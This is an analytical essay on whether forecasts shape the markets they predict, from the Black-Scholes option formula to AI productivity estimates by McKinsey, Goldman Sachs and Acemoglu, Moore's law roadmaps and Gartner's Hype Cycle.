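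Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100 million and wants to protect $90 million of that for three months. If volatility is 20% and the interest rate is zero, the fund should start by selling futures against about 13% of its shares. If the market then immediately falls by 10%, the proportion rises to 48%, so the fund has to sell roughly another $31 million of futures into a falling market. One fund can do this without noticeably moving prices. If many funds do it together, their sales push prices down further, and under the formula each of them has to sell again.

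Portfolio insurance contradicts the theory in two ways. The hedging calculation assumes that a trader can buy and sell without moving the price, which is false when many traders follow the same rule. Forced selling also makes very large falls more likely than the bell curve allows. Portfolio insurance could therefore be a case of counterperformativity, in which using a model undermines it. MacKenzie writes in the column that portfolio insurance "probably" made the falls worse, but in the 2006 book that its share of the blame seems impossible to determine. The crash clearly ended the formula's close fit, but it is uncertain whether the formula helped to cause the crash.

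### Did the use of the formula cause the fit?

One strong objection is that Black-Scholes was simply the correct way to price options, and traders took a few years to learn it. Economists have derived the equation in several independent ways. Before Black and Scholes published, the mathematician Edward Thorp was already hedging options with shares in the same proportion and regularly earning more than the riskless rate. His profits suggest that the old prices were wrong whether or not anyone believed the formula.

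MacKenzie replies by pointing to the skew, the departure of option prices from the formula after the 1987 crash. If traders had learned the correct price by 1980, they should not have abandoned it later. This shows that the formula was not permanently correct, but a critic can answer that it was a good approximation until crashes became a serious concern, and that traders then learned something new. A harsher critic could say that the crash proves the formula never fitted the financial world.

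That last objection conflates the formula's fit to option prices with its fit to movements in share prices. Option prices came close to the formula's for about a decade because the people setting them were using it. Movements in share prices never followed the bell curve closely, and trading from Black's sheets could not make them do so. If the risk of a crash was there all along, using the formula pulled option prices towards a figure that left out that risk, which is a stronger effect than helping traders learn the right price.

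Another explanation for the fit is that trading became cheaper. As commissions fell and borrowing became easier, the market would have approached the formula's ideal conditions even if no trader had heard of Black and Scholes. MacKenzie accepts part of this, and includes new technology and campaigning by free-market economists among the causes. But many market conditions changed slowly in the 1970s, while the fit improved rapidly. Cheaper trading also can't explain why the fit broke down in 1987. Some of the fall in costs came from the use of the theory itself, as with the banks, though nobody has measured how much.

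The evidence hardest to reconcile with this account comes from the nineteenth century. In *Option markets and implied volatility*, Mixon (2009) compared quotations for options on 17 American stocks, most of them railways, from January 1873 to June 1875 with options on 20 stocks from 2001 to 2004. Seven regularities known from modern markets were already present in the 1870s, including a skew and the tendency of skews on different stocks to move together. Traders evidently did not need the formula to price options in a recognisably modern way.

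Options had become less expensive relative to how much the shares moved. In the 1870s implied volatility averaged 49.7%, while actual volatility was 24.7%. In the modern sample the figures were 43.1% and 37.8%. To date the change, Mixon followed one stock, McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990. Its implied volatility exceeded its actual volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the Chicago exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards, and the drop came almost at once. Mixon concludes that the exchange directly caused the boom in options and that the theory played a supporting role. In the old market a few wealthy individuals sold options and small speculators could only buy them. The exchange let many more people sell, so sellers could no longer charge so much for bearing the risk.

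The timing is evidence against the formula being the main reason options became cheaper, although drafts of Black and Scholes's paper had existed since 1970 and McDonald's is only one company. The formula may still have contributed. MacKenzie argues that it and its hedging method gave people the confidence to sell options at lower prices, and an exchange open to new sellers needs people willing to sell.

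Mixon's findings bear less directly on MacKenzie's main claim, which concerns the prices of options relative to each other. For single stocks, the skew changed sign during the 1870s and again during the 1970s and 1980s, and settled into its present direction by the 1990s. So the formula probably never made implied volatilities uniform, even when it fit best. Yet if option traders produce a skew on their own, the close fit of index options before the crash looks like the exception. The wide use of a formula that requires uniformity is a natural explanation for that fit.

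In *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006), the sociologist Kieran Healy raised a different worry about the whole approach. He notes that a market consists of people's actions, so in a trivial sense people "perform" every economic theory they use. The claim is interesting only if using the formula moved prices to where they would not otherwise have gone. MacKenzie is more cautious about this than many who cite the case. He writes that traders' use of the sheets "plausibly" helped to drive prices towards the formula, but adds that "one cannot be certain". That seems right. The spreading mechanism is specific, it acted on the quantity that economists tested, and the timing fits. But there was only one Chicago exchange, and nobody can observe what its prices would have been without Black's sheets.

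### What made the formula hold

If the sociologists are broadly right, three features of the case explain why using the formula brought prices closer to it.

People built the option-pricing formula into tools and rules. Traders read its prices off a sheet, and market makers got credit if their hedges matched the formula. Index funds are a similar case. Finance theorists had argued that professional stock-pickers do not systematically beat the market, and fund companies turned the argument into a product that holds the whole index. One theory, the Capital Asset Pricing Model, led to the plainly false conclusion that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets. The popularity of index funds has made that conclusion less false, and an investor can buy one without having heard of the theory.

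Traders also made money by following the formula, whether or not they cared if it was true. A spreader who saw one call with an implied volatility of 25% next to another at 30% had an immediate reason to trade.

Finally, traders could profit from mispriced options. In MacKenzie's example of a mistaken formula, which gives double the right price, the call above would cost $11.96, and anyone could sell it at that price and reproduce its payoff for about $5.98. This arbitrage pulled prices towards a roughly correct formula and would have driven a badly wrong one out of use. It did less to correct an error that cost traders nothing until October 1987.

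A forecast of AI adoption can meet the first condition if firms build it into their budgets, and it may meet the second where a firm gains by buying what its rivals buy. It hardly meets the third, because nobody can earn a riskless profit when a firm buys more or less AI than an analyst predicted, so nothing as quick as arbitrage pulls adoption towards the forecast.

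## What the large AI impact forecasts assume about adoption

Most of the best-known AI forecasts predicted very little about adoption. They assumed some level of it, often full adoption, and calculated what it would be worth. Whether these forecasts could have changed adoption depends partly on what they predicted about it.

In 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. That year, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that it could eventually raise world output by 7% and expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. The economist Daron Acemoglu responded in 2024 with a far lower estimate, a gain of about 0.7% in American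 productivity over ten years. The largest source of disagreement is the share of AI-capable work that firms will find worth giving to AI.

### The formula

Economists who make such estimates usually start from tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice, because a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. In its simplest form the calculation is:

Gain = E × W × S × A

E is the share of all work, by value, that AI could do or greatly speed up, which economists call exposed work. W is the share of exposed work that is worth automating; some isn't, because a person is cheaper. S is the saving on each automated task. A is adoption, the share of the work worth automating that firms have automated by a given year.

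Suppose 20% of work is exposed to AI, half of that is worth automating, and AI cuts its cost by 30%. The economy gains 3% if every firm that would benefit uses AI, but only 0.3% if a tenth of them do. Leaving the adoption rate out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to 100%.

The multiplication relies on a version of Hulten's theorem (1978), which *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies to AI. If invoicing accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the whole economy gains about 0.2%. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small savings.

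The usual figure for E comes from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They counted a task as exposed if AI would halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 made these judgements, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026). The raters did not need to know whether any firm had bought an AI system, so the ratings do not measure adoption.

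Averaging the ratings across an occupation can also mislead. *The Jagged Global Economy* gives the example of tasks that form a chain. If AI drafts a contract in minutes but a lawyer still needs three days to check it, the client waits almost as long as before, even though much of the lawyer's work counts as exposed.

### What McKinsey, PwC and Goldman Sachs assumed

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) contains two calculations that treat adoption in opposite ways. For the first, the researchers listed 63 uses of generative AI in 16 business functions, such as answering customers or writing software, and added up what each could be worth across all industries to get a total of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion. They did not say when this value would be reached, and their figure for banking holds only "if the use cases were fully implemented". The total is therefore an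 estimate of potential value that assumes 100% adoption.

The second calculation covers about 2,100 work activities in some 850 occupations. Experts assessed when technology would match human performance in various capabilities, and McKinsey concluded that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of employees' time. The researchers then modelled how long it would take to build usable products, when those products would cost less than wages, and how fast earlier technologies had spread. They concluded that half of the work done in 2023 would be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060.

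That thirty-year window leads to a wide range of growth estimates. McKinsey estimated that generative AI would contribute 0.1% to 0.6% a year to productivity growth through 2040, depending on the speed of adoption and on what workers do with the time they save. Over the 17 years from 2023, the low figure adds up to less than 2% and the high one to almost 11%. McKinsey's higher range of 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year covers generative AI together with all other automation technologies.

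*Sizing the Prize* (PwC, 2017) forecasts AI's impact in 2030, so its modellers had to assume how far AI would have spread by then. They used a model of the whole economy in which households and firms respond to changing prices. The report attributes $6.6 trillion of its $15.7 trillion total to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more because AI had made products better and more personal. More than half of the total therefore depends on consumers wanting these products as well as on firms adopting AI.

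In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used O\*NET, an American database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They classed 13 of O\*NET's 39 kinds of work activity as exposed to AI, and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, where level 4 includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They excluded occupations that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of American work, from 46% in office administration to 4% in maintenance.

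Goldman's economists then estimated that generative AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, starting once about half of businesses have adopted it. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that point about 20 years after the breakthroughs behind them. The economists also estimated that if firms took 20 years to realise the gains instead of ten, the yearly boost would roughly halve, and over 30 years it would fall to a third.

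In March 2023, Goldman Sachs published an estimate that AI could raise world output by 7%. Hatzius and colleagues considered the timing of this effect so uncertain that they left AI out of the bank's own growth forecasts.

The table shows which factors the authors measured, which they or others estimated by judgment, and which they assumed. The McKinsey column covers the estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion.

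| Factor | McKinsey | Hatzius and colleagues | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed work (E) | Judged: staff listed 63 uses | Judged: economists chose 13 of 39 kinds of activity and a level of difficulty | Judged: people and GPT-4 rated tasks |
| Share worth automating (W) | Assumed: all of it | Assumed: all of it | Modelled: 23%, from a study of computer vision |
| Saving per task (S) | Judged, use by use | Partly measured, in firms that used earlier kinds of AI | Measured, in two studies of generative AI |
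| Adoption (A) | Assumed: complete, with no date | Assumed: half of businesses when the gains begin, with no date | Assumed: complete within ten years wherever it pays |

None of the three forecasts measured adoption, and only Acemoglu's includes both a date and a limit on how much of the exposed work firms will automate.

### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu explained his inputs to Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, an issue of a Goldman Sachs research series. He took the share of exposed work, 19.9%, from Eloundou and colleagues. Another study, of computer vision, had estimated that only 23% of the tasks the technology could do would be cheap enough to automate within ten years, and he applied that share to all exposed work. For the saving he used 27% of labour costs, the average from two studies of people working with generative AI. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the exposed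 tasks, so the full calculation is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu himself estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.66% over the decade. This implies a labour share slightly below 57%. He lowered the estimate to 0.53% because AI will probably save less on tasks that are hard to learn. He estimates a larger gain in output, about 0.9%, because firms that automate also invest in equipment.

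This estimate differs from McKinsey's because of W, the share worth automating. If W is 100%, as McKinsey assumed, Acemoglu's other inputs give a gain of about 3%. McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion was roughly 2.6% to 4.4% of world output, based on Goldman's economists equating 7% of world output with almost $7 trillion. The comparison is crude, because Acemoglu's figure is for American productivity and McKinsey's is for value worldwide. Still, someone who accepted Acemoglu's views on what AI can do and how much it saves could reach a total in McKinsey's range by assuming that firms automate everything they can.

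Acemoglu's growth estimate is close to the bottom of McKinsey's range for generative AI. He forecasts 0.9% over ten years, or about 0.09% a year, and McKinsey's lowest figure is 0.1%. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) make the gap look much larger by comparing Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year with McKinsey's 3.4. They mention that the 3.4 combines generative AI with other technologies, but a reader who remembers only the two numbers will think that economists differ about generative AI by a factor of almost fifty.

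Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs, writing in the same issue as Acemoglu's interview, broke down the gap between Acemoglu's 0.53% and the bank's 9.2% for the same measure of productivity. Of the 8.7 points, 4.3 came from Acemoglu's assumption that only some exposed tasks are worth automating. Another 2.4 came from workers moving to other jobs and from new tasks, both of which Acemoglu left out. Larger savings and higher output from workers who keep their jobs accounted for 1.7 points, and the share of exposed work accounted for only 0.3.

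So the most important factor is also one of the weakest, because the 23% describes a different technology, computer vision, and depends on costs, which can change quickly. Briggs conceded that automating many exposed tasks was not cost-effective in 2024 and might not become so within ten years, but he expected costs to fall as they usually do with new technologies. Goldman Sachs' *China's advances could boost AI impact on global GDP* applied this reasoning after the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly built a capable model cheaply. Briggs argued that lower costs could speed up adoption and so increase AI's effect on growth.

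*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research. It adds that even a moderate shift towards research that uses more computing power could double productivity growth. Acemoglu accepts that AI could transform science, but in 2024 he expected few such changes within ten years, a judgement about speed that none of the factors in his formula captures.

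*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how far the result moves when someone changes two inputs. Its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. Extending this trend for ten years replaces Acemoglu's saving of 27% with a productivity effect of 175.1%, and the calculation drops the 23% altogether:

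0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

This is 28 times the result from Acemoglu's inputs. The change to W accounts for a factor of 4.3 and the change to S for a factor of 6.5. But the change to S is questionable, because no firm can save more than 100% of a cost. If 175.1% means that workers get 2.75 times as much done in an hour, each task takes about 64% less time, and the gain falls to about 7%. That is still ten times the result from Acemoglu's inputs, and it rests on the assumption that firms will use AI for every exposed task within ten years.

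### Reading potential as a forecast

All these calculations turn an assumption about adoption into a sum of money. McKinsey's $4.4 trillion is not a prediction of how many firms will use generative AI in 2030. A reader who takes it for a forecast has unknowingly accepted a forecast of 100% adoption. When firms in the invented proportional market fully believed the forecast they were given, a forecast of 100% raised adoption the most.

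McKinsey has encouraged people to read its estimates as forecasts. Its blog announced that its researchers "project" that generative AI can add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion. Consultants and journalists had already treated McKinsey's 2018 estimate that AI would add $13 trillion by 2030 as a forecast, citing it in slides, memos and headlines as a reason to invest. *Looking Under the Hood of AI's Dubious Models* (Edwards, 2021) points out that the researchers had clearly told readers not to treat their figures this way.

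Edwards also reports that the 2018 model drew on a survey of 3,000 firms about how much they used AI and how much they expected to use it. The estimate was therefore based partly on firms' expectations, and it was then presented to firms as evidence of what to expect. An executive who planned to use more AI after reading it may have been responding partly to other executives' guesses.

The firms' later publications show the role of adoption more clearly. By 2024 Goldman's economists had included AI in their growth forecasts. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034, about a quarter of the 1.5 points they had estimated for a period of widespread adoption. Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that generative AI would raise productivity by around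 15% "when fully adopted". At the time, only 9.3% of American companies reported using it in production in the previous two weeks.

PwC moved to scenarios in *Value in Motion* (2025), which estimated that AI could make the world economy about 15% larger by 2035 if people trust it and governments cooperate, but only about 1% larger in the worst case. McKinsey's *Agents, Robots, and Us* (2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, though its researchers stressed that this was not a forecast of job losses. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that, by March 2026, Goldman's analysts saw no link between AI and productivity across the economy, though they found gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

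### From exposure to job losses

The most famous exposure figure dates from 2013, before generative AI, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine measures of what each job demands, such as dexterity, originality and negotiation. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and the 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

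Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would disappear. In terms of the formula, they estimated E and left out the other three factors. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) calls their result an estimate of susceptibility, and treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. A job can pass through the first three without disappearing. For example, a bookkeeper whose firm automates data entry may spend the time chasing unpaid bills.

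Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs blurred these distinctions when they plotted the 47% next to their own 25% in one chart, as estimates of the share of employment exposed to automation by AI. Frey and Osborne counted every worker in a high-risk occupation as at risk, whereas Hatzius and colleagues added up the exposed parts of jobs. If ten workers each spend 30% of their time on exposed tasks, that adds up to three full-time jobs under Goldman's method, even though AI could not do any of the ten jobs alone.

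The 300 million jobs are a total of this kind. In the same paper, Goldman's economists assumed that AI would replace workers only in jobs where at least half of the work was exposed, so it would replace about 7% of American workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. In 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7% of workers if firms adopt it widely, within a range of 3% to 14%. They also estimated that only 2.5% of jobs would be at risk if firms across the economy adopted AI's current uses and cut staff in proportion to the time saved.

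People who repeat a forecast tend to keep the number and drop the conditions. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers could see AI affect at least a tenth of their tasks. Euronews reported in its headline that 80% of workers "could see their jobs impacted", leaving out the tenth, and the headline in the trade magazine B&T was "OpenAI reckons ChatGPT can almost definitely make you redundant". Both articles are in the references of *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026). The Consulting Report, a trade publication, changed McKinsey's 60% to 70% of employees' time to "60–70% of employees' jobs". Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* has "will" in the headline and "could" in the first sentence.

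Exposure ratings were better at predicting where people would use AI than how much they would use it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of millions of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found that people used it most for the kinds of task that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed, especially writing software and other text. But overall use was lower than the ratings suggested. People used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations.

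The distinction matters once employers act on the figures. Merritt and colleagues used Goldman's 2023 research as a source for two short videos they showed to managers, one on AI's productivity benefits and one on its potential to displace workers. The same research could support either message because it estimates how much might change, and readers have to estimate how much of that will. Some employers may already be making that estimate. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman's analysts saw a "nascent reluctance to hire in anticipation of potential productivity gains" in March 2026.

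## How shared expectations organise a technology market

An employer who stops hiring because they expect AI to raise productivity soon is acting on a forecast. Sociologists of technology have studied this kind of behaviour since the 1990s. They mostly look at what people do with a forecast, such as raising money or recruiting partners, rather than whether it is right. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can show that it is useful and somebody has to keep paying for it. The Expectations Network, which researchers in this field set up in 2002, adds that early hype is often far out of proportion to the eventual results.

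Arbitrage quickly pulled option prices towards the Black-Scholes formula. The sociology of expectations describes a slower mechanism, in which people publicly commit to an expectation and then have to explain any failure to meet it.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) examines a research project at the Dutch chemical company Akzo, the growth of membrane technology (filtering liquids and gases through thin films) and the international race to develop high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements, a process later scholars call the promise-requirement cycle.

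A hypothetical insurer illustrates the steps. The chief executive tells shareholders that AI will make claims handling much cheaper, a promise too vague to be proved wrong. It wins support, so the board sets aside £5 million and appoints a manager, who for a while does not have to show a profit. That support creates obligations. The finance director asks what the money will buy, and the manager answers that AI will settle 30% of small claims by the end of next year. To meet this requirement, staff draw up a work plan to choose a supplier, rewrite the claims process and retrain claims handlers. When the year ends, the board compares the result with the target, and the manager makes a new promise, which may be bolder or more modest.

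If AI settles only 20% of small claims, the insurer has fallen short of the chief executive's promise but has still adopted AI. From the second step on, nobody had to believe the promise. A claims handler who thinks the system is useless still has to work towards the 30%. MacKenzie made the same point about models built into procedures.

Competitors keep the cycle going. At conferences on membranes, van Lente heard people talk about missing the boat and ask what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got. Each firm took the others' activity as evidence that the field was real, and its own response became evidence for them. Palacio-Vera would call these firms trackers. One interviewee counted van Lente's research as a sign that membranes mattered, since a university was now writing their history.

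Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) drew such findings together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, the editorial for a journal's special issue. They argue that expectations attract investment and also divide up the work, because people who share a picture of the future can see their own part in it. Unlike the depositors at Merton's bank, who acted alone and in fear, the membrane researchers were coordinating.

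The cycle can also stall. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, found that vague promises influenced policy debates but could hinder their own fulfilment. Nobody had said what customers would eventually want, so companies hesitated to invest and waited for each other. If this holds for AI, the size of a forecast probably matters less than how specific it is. Gartner's 40% forecast for AI agents specifies a product and a date, whereas McKinsey's $4.4 trillion figure gives a software company no specific product to build.

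### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that became a work plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, taking chips from about 60 components to 65,000. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which multiplies the number of components by 32 in a decade instead of about 1,000.

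At first Moore was only extending a trend. From the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, turned the trend into a schedule. Its roadmaps gave a year of production for each future generation of chips and listed what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by then. Later editions, drawn up internationally, marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Engineers therefore had a deadline for solving each of these problems, set only to keep the trend going.

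The schedule was useful because no chipmaker could produce a new generation alone. Suppose the printing machines, the materials and the test equipment come from three suppliers, who could be ready in 20, 24 and 30 months. The first supplier gains little by finishing early, because the chipmaker has to wait for the other two. If everyone works to a published date of 24 months, the first supplier can slow down, and the industry can see that the third needs help. Moore later said his prediction had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

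Companies also beat the schedule. The 1994 roadmap projected chips with 0.18-micrometre features for 2001, but manufacturers were selling them in 1999. One likely reason is that competitors treated the published date as the date to beat.

Smaller transistors were faster and cheaper, so companies would have pursued them without any forecast. The roadmaps probably affected the direction of progress less than its pace and the order in which engineers tackled problems. They could not sustain that pace indefinitely, because new generations of chips became harder and more expensive to make. The industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016. The industry's progress also shaped the forecast, which Moore revised in 1975.

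The engineers who wrote the roadmaps worked for the companies that would carry them out, whereas a forecast of how many firms will use AI comes true only if thousands of buyers who never agreed to it act as predicted. Gartner's 40% forecast is closer to a roadmap, because a fairly small number of large software companies could put agents into most enterprise applications.

### The Hype Cycle

Analyst firms turned expectations into something they could sell. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh, who interviewed analysts about this work, call the results "promissory products" in *After Hype* (2026). The most famous is Gartner's Hype Cycle, which the analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995. It plots expectations over time as a curve that rises from an "Innovation Trigger" to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drops into a "Trough of Disillusionment" and climbs a "Slope of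 Enlightenment" to a "Plateau of Productivity". Analysts place each technology on the curve as a dot. More than 100 versions now exist, and together they have covered nearly 2,000 technologies.

Fenn told Pollock and Williams that the chart was originally "an adopter beware type of message". Buyers who rushed in at the peak risked paying for technology that did not work yet. But she also thought that waiting too long could threaten a company's survival, and over time analysts used the chart more to advise clients when to buy than to warn them off. They sort clients by appetite for risk into Type A (aggressive), Type B (moderate) and Type C (conservative). One analyst gave the example of accounting and personnel software delivered over the internet, when that was new. He would tell Type B and C clients that it was not for them yet, and Type A clients that it had passed the peak, so they could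 adopt it early if they knew what to watch for.

In *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of the book, Pollock and Williams argue that Gartner's chart encourages buyers to behave like investors, who look for the right moment to take a risk. The chart also shifts the question from whether to buy to when, and a manager who asks when to buy has already half accepted that the company will buy. Gartner can mark a technology as likely to become obsolete before it reaches the plateau, but the curve always ends in widespread, productive use. Clients who use it to plan their purchases are therefore using a forecast of adoption, even though the chart gives no percentage.

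### Does the curve describe anything?

Fenn calls the chart a mirror held up to reality. The charts cannot show whether she is right, because Gartner's analysts draw the curve first and then place technologies on it. The vertical axis has no unit. An analyst who moves a dot from the peak to the trough is applying the theory that technologies follow that path, so such moves are not evidence for the theory, however many there are.

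Analysts look at evidence when they place the dots, including financial forecasts, talks with clients and vendors, and Google Trends. One called the final placement a "judgment call". Dozens of analysts may argue over a single chart, and one said 400 could be involved. Arguing with colleagues probably restrains an analyst who has become too attached to a technology, but the placement is still a judgement.

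Other habits make mistakes hard to see. One analyst said that they never move a dot backwards because that would mean admitting an error, but Edge AI and Cloud AI Services moved forward on the AI chart in 2023 and back in 2024. Another said that a technology now stays on the chart for three years at most, to make room for new ones, so it may leave before it has had time to reach the plateau or fail. One analyst could not remember anyone at the firm pointing out how much smartphones would matter, and Gartner now uses the case to train new staff.

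Research outside Gartner gives little support to the curve as a general law. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine found that patterns of hype varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. Enthusiasm often rises and falls, but the shape, the depth of the disappointment and the recovery differ from case to case, so a buyer cannot use a standard curve to predict when a technology will recover.

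Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts the usual story that AI has gone through cycles of hype and disappointment. In that story, excitement twice gave way to an "AI winter", in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, when investors lost faith. Galanos argues that AI is a bundle of techniques, which researchers kept developing through both winters, sometimes under other names, and that hype moved from one social group to another instead of simply fading. If Galanos is right, a single dot for "artificial intelligence" on a hype curve averages over groups whose expectations are moving in opposite directions.

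The chart would also become less accurate if enough people followed it. If most buyers held back at the peak and bought in the trough, as a cautious reading of the chart suggests, the peak would be lower and the trough would almost disappear. The chart could also help to make its own prediction come true, because putting a technology at the peak may lead journalists and investors to expect a disappointment and help to cause one. Nobody knows which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to notice.

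### Wild hype and tamed hype

The Hype Cycle is one of several such products. Gartner's Magic Quadrant ranks competing suppliers, its Cool Vendor reports pick out promising young companies, and analysts define the market categories in which suppliers compete. Suppliers present their plans to analysts in private briefings.

Pollock and Williams use these products to distinguish two kinds of hype. "Hype in the wild" is familiar from the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, when entrepreneurs made bold claims, reporters repeated them, and people had moved on by the time the claims failed. "Tamed hype" passes through analysts, who sort and compare the claims and advise clients when to act on them. Analyst firms built much of this system after the dotcom crash.

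Pollock and Williams claim that taming makes promises easier to test. In a briefing, an analyst can ask a company to justify its projections, which often leads the company to tone down its claims. A category lets buyers compare rival companies' promises. Pollock and Williams concede that analysts cannot verify a claim about the future, but think analysts can judge which claims are more likely to come true.

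This seems right for some claims. An experienced analyst can find out whether a product exists, whether customers use it and whether the supplier has missed its last three deadlines. But nothing in a briefing lets the analyst check a claim about how large a market will be in 2030. An analyst firm that has published its own forecast for that market is also hardly a detached judge of a supplier who quotes that forecast.

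Companies also learn what analysts look for. In *Managed Channels*, Pollock and Williams describe "analyst relations" professionals who coach suppliers to fit their story to the analysts' framework and prepare for awkward questions. Pollock and Williams give the example of Juvo, a financial technology company that offered a digital financial identity to people with little access to banks. Analysts took little notice. Juvo then described itself as "financial identity as a service", a label that fitted the way analysts sort the market, and later won their endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. King and Mertens would call this interpretive sensitivity, as in the example of the teacher who marks more kindly. One success is not enough to establish that the new label won the partnership, but the case shows what a company might think worth changing.

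Besides changing labels, suppliers sometimes alter their plans to suit the Hype Cycle, an analyst told researchers, for example by speeding up work on a technology or cutting back. If an analyst later finds that suppliers are investing heavily in that technology, the investment is partly a result of the chart. Some suppliers also pay the firms that rate them.

According to Pollock and Williams, analyst firms tamed the 2024 hype about generative AI by dividing the technology into fields such as generative design, autonomous coding and AI safety tooling, each with its own adoption curve. Pollock and Williams believe that companies that took these curves seriously were better placed to find partners and anticipate regulation than those that dismissed them. But companies with the staff to follow analysts closely are probably better organised in other ways too, which could explain the advantage.

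### The excitement about chatbots

Wild hype about AI persists. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) traced how chatbots became a sensation, using six chatbots' websites, public statements by 17 prominent figures in technology and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis found four recurring elements: companies presented text-generating systems as sources of knowledge, journalists dwelt on the uncanny things chatbots wrote, the press portrayed the subject as a battle between technology giants, and prominent figures spoke of AI in terms of apocalypse or salvation.

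Talk of a battle has the same effect as the questions about Shell and Japan at the membrane conferences, because managers who read about a race learn that their rivals have already started. Frightening stories can also help to sell a technology, since an AI that might take over must be powerful. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, had already asked why pessimistic stories about AI did so well. A forecast of mass unemployment may therefore encourage firms to adopt AI as effectively as a forecast of growth.

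Bareis argues that the promoters could not have created the hype alone and that journalists and users had to spread it. But users also had their own reason to try ChatGPT, because it was free and anyone curious could test it in a minute, unlike an industrial membrane. It had 100 million users by February 2023, and a study of public statements cannot separate those who came because of the headlines from those who came because a friend showed them something useful. Bareis also defines hype as the promotion of an exaggerated and implausible value, so calling a forecast hype requires first judging what AI will be able to do.

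Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype could damage their research, because people expected or feared more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. Both statements fit the promise-requirement cycle. Researchers exaggerate to get support, then complain when the support turns into obligations.

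The sums invested are much larger now. Hendrix (2026) writes in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the trillions going into AI both require hype and compound it. A company that has spent billions on data centres has to keep expectations high enough to justify the next round, and its competitors point to its spending when they ask for money of their own.

### What interviews and documents can show

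Interviews are good evidence of how people frame a decision. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that large American banks would spend their innovation budgets on the basis of Hype Cycles. Another recalled clients who had bought a technology early because the chart showed it advancing, and then could not use it. In MacKenzie's terms this is more than generic performativity, since the chart seems to have changed what the clients did, though they may have been looking for a reason to buy. Documents can add dates to this evidence. If a budget request cites a chart published a month earlier, the chart was at least part of the argument for the spending.

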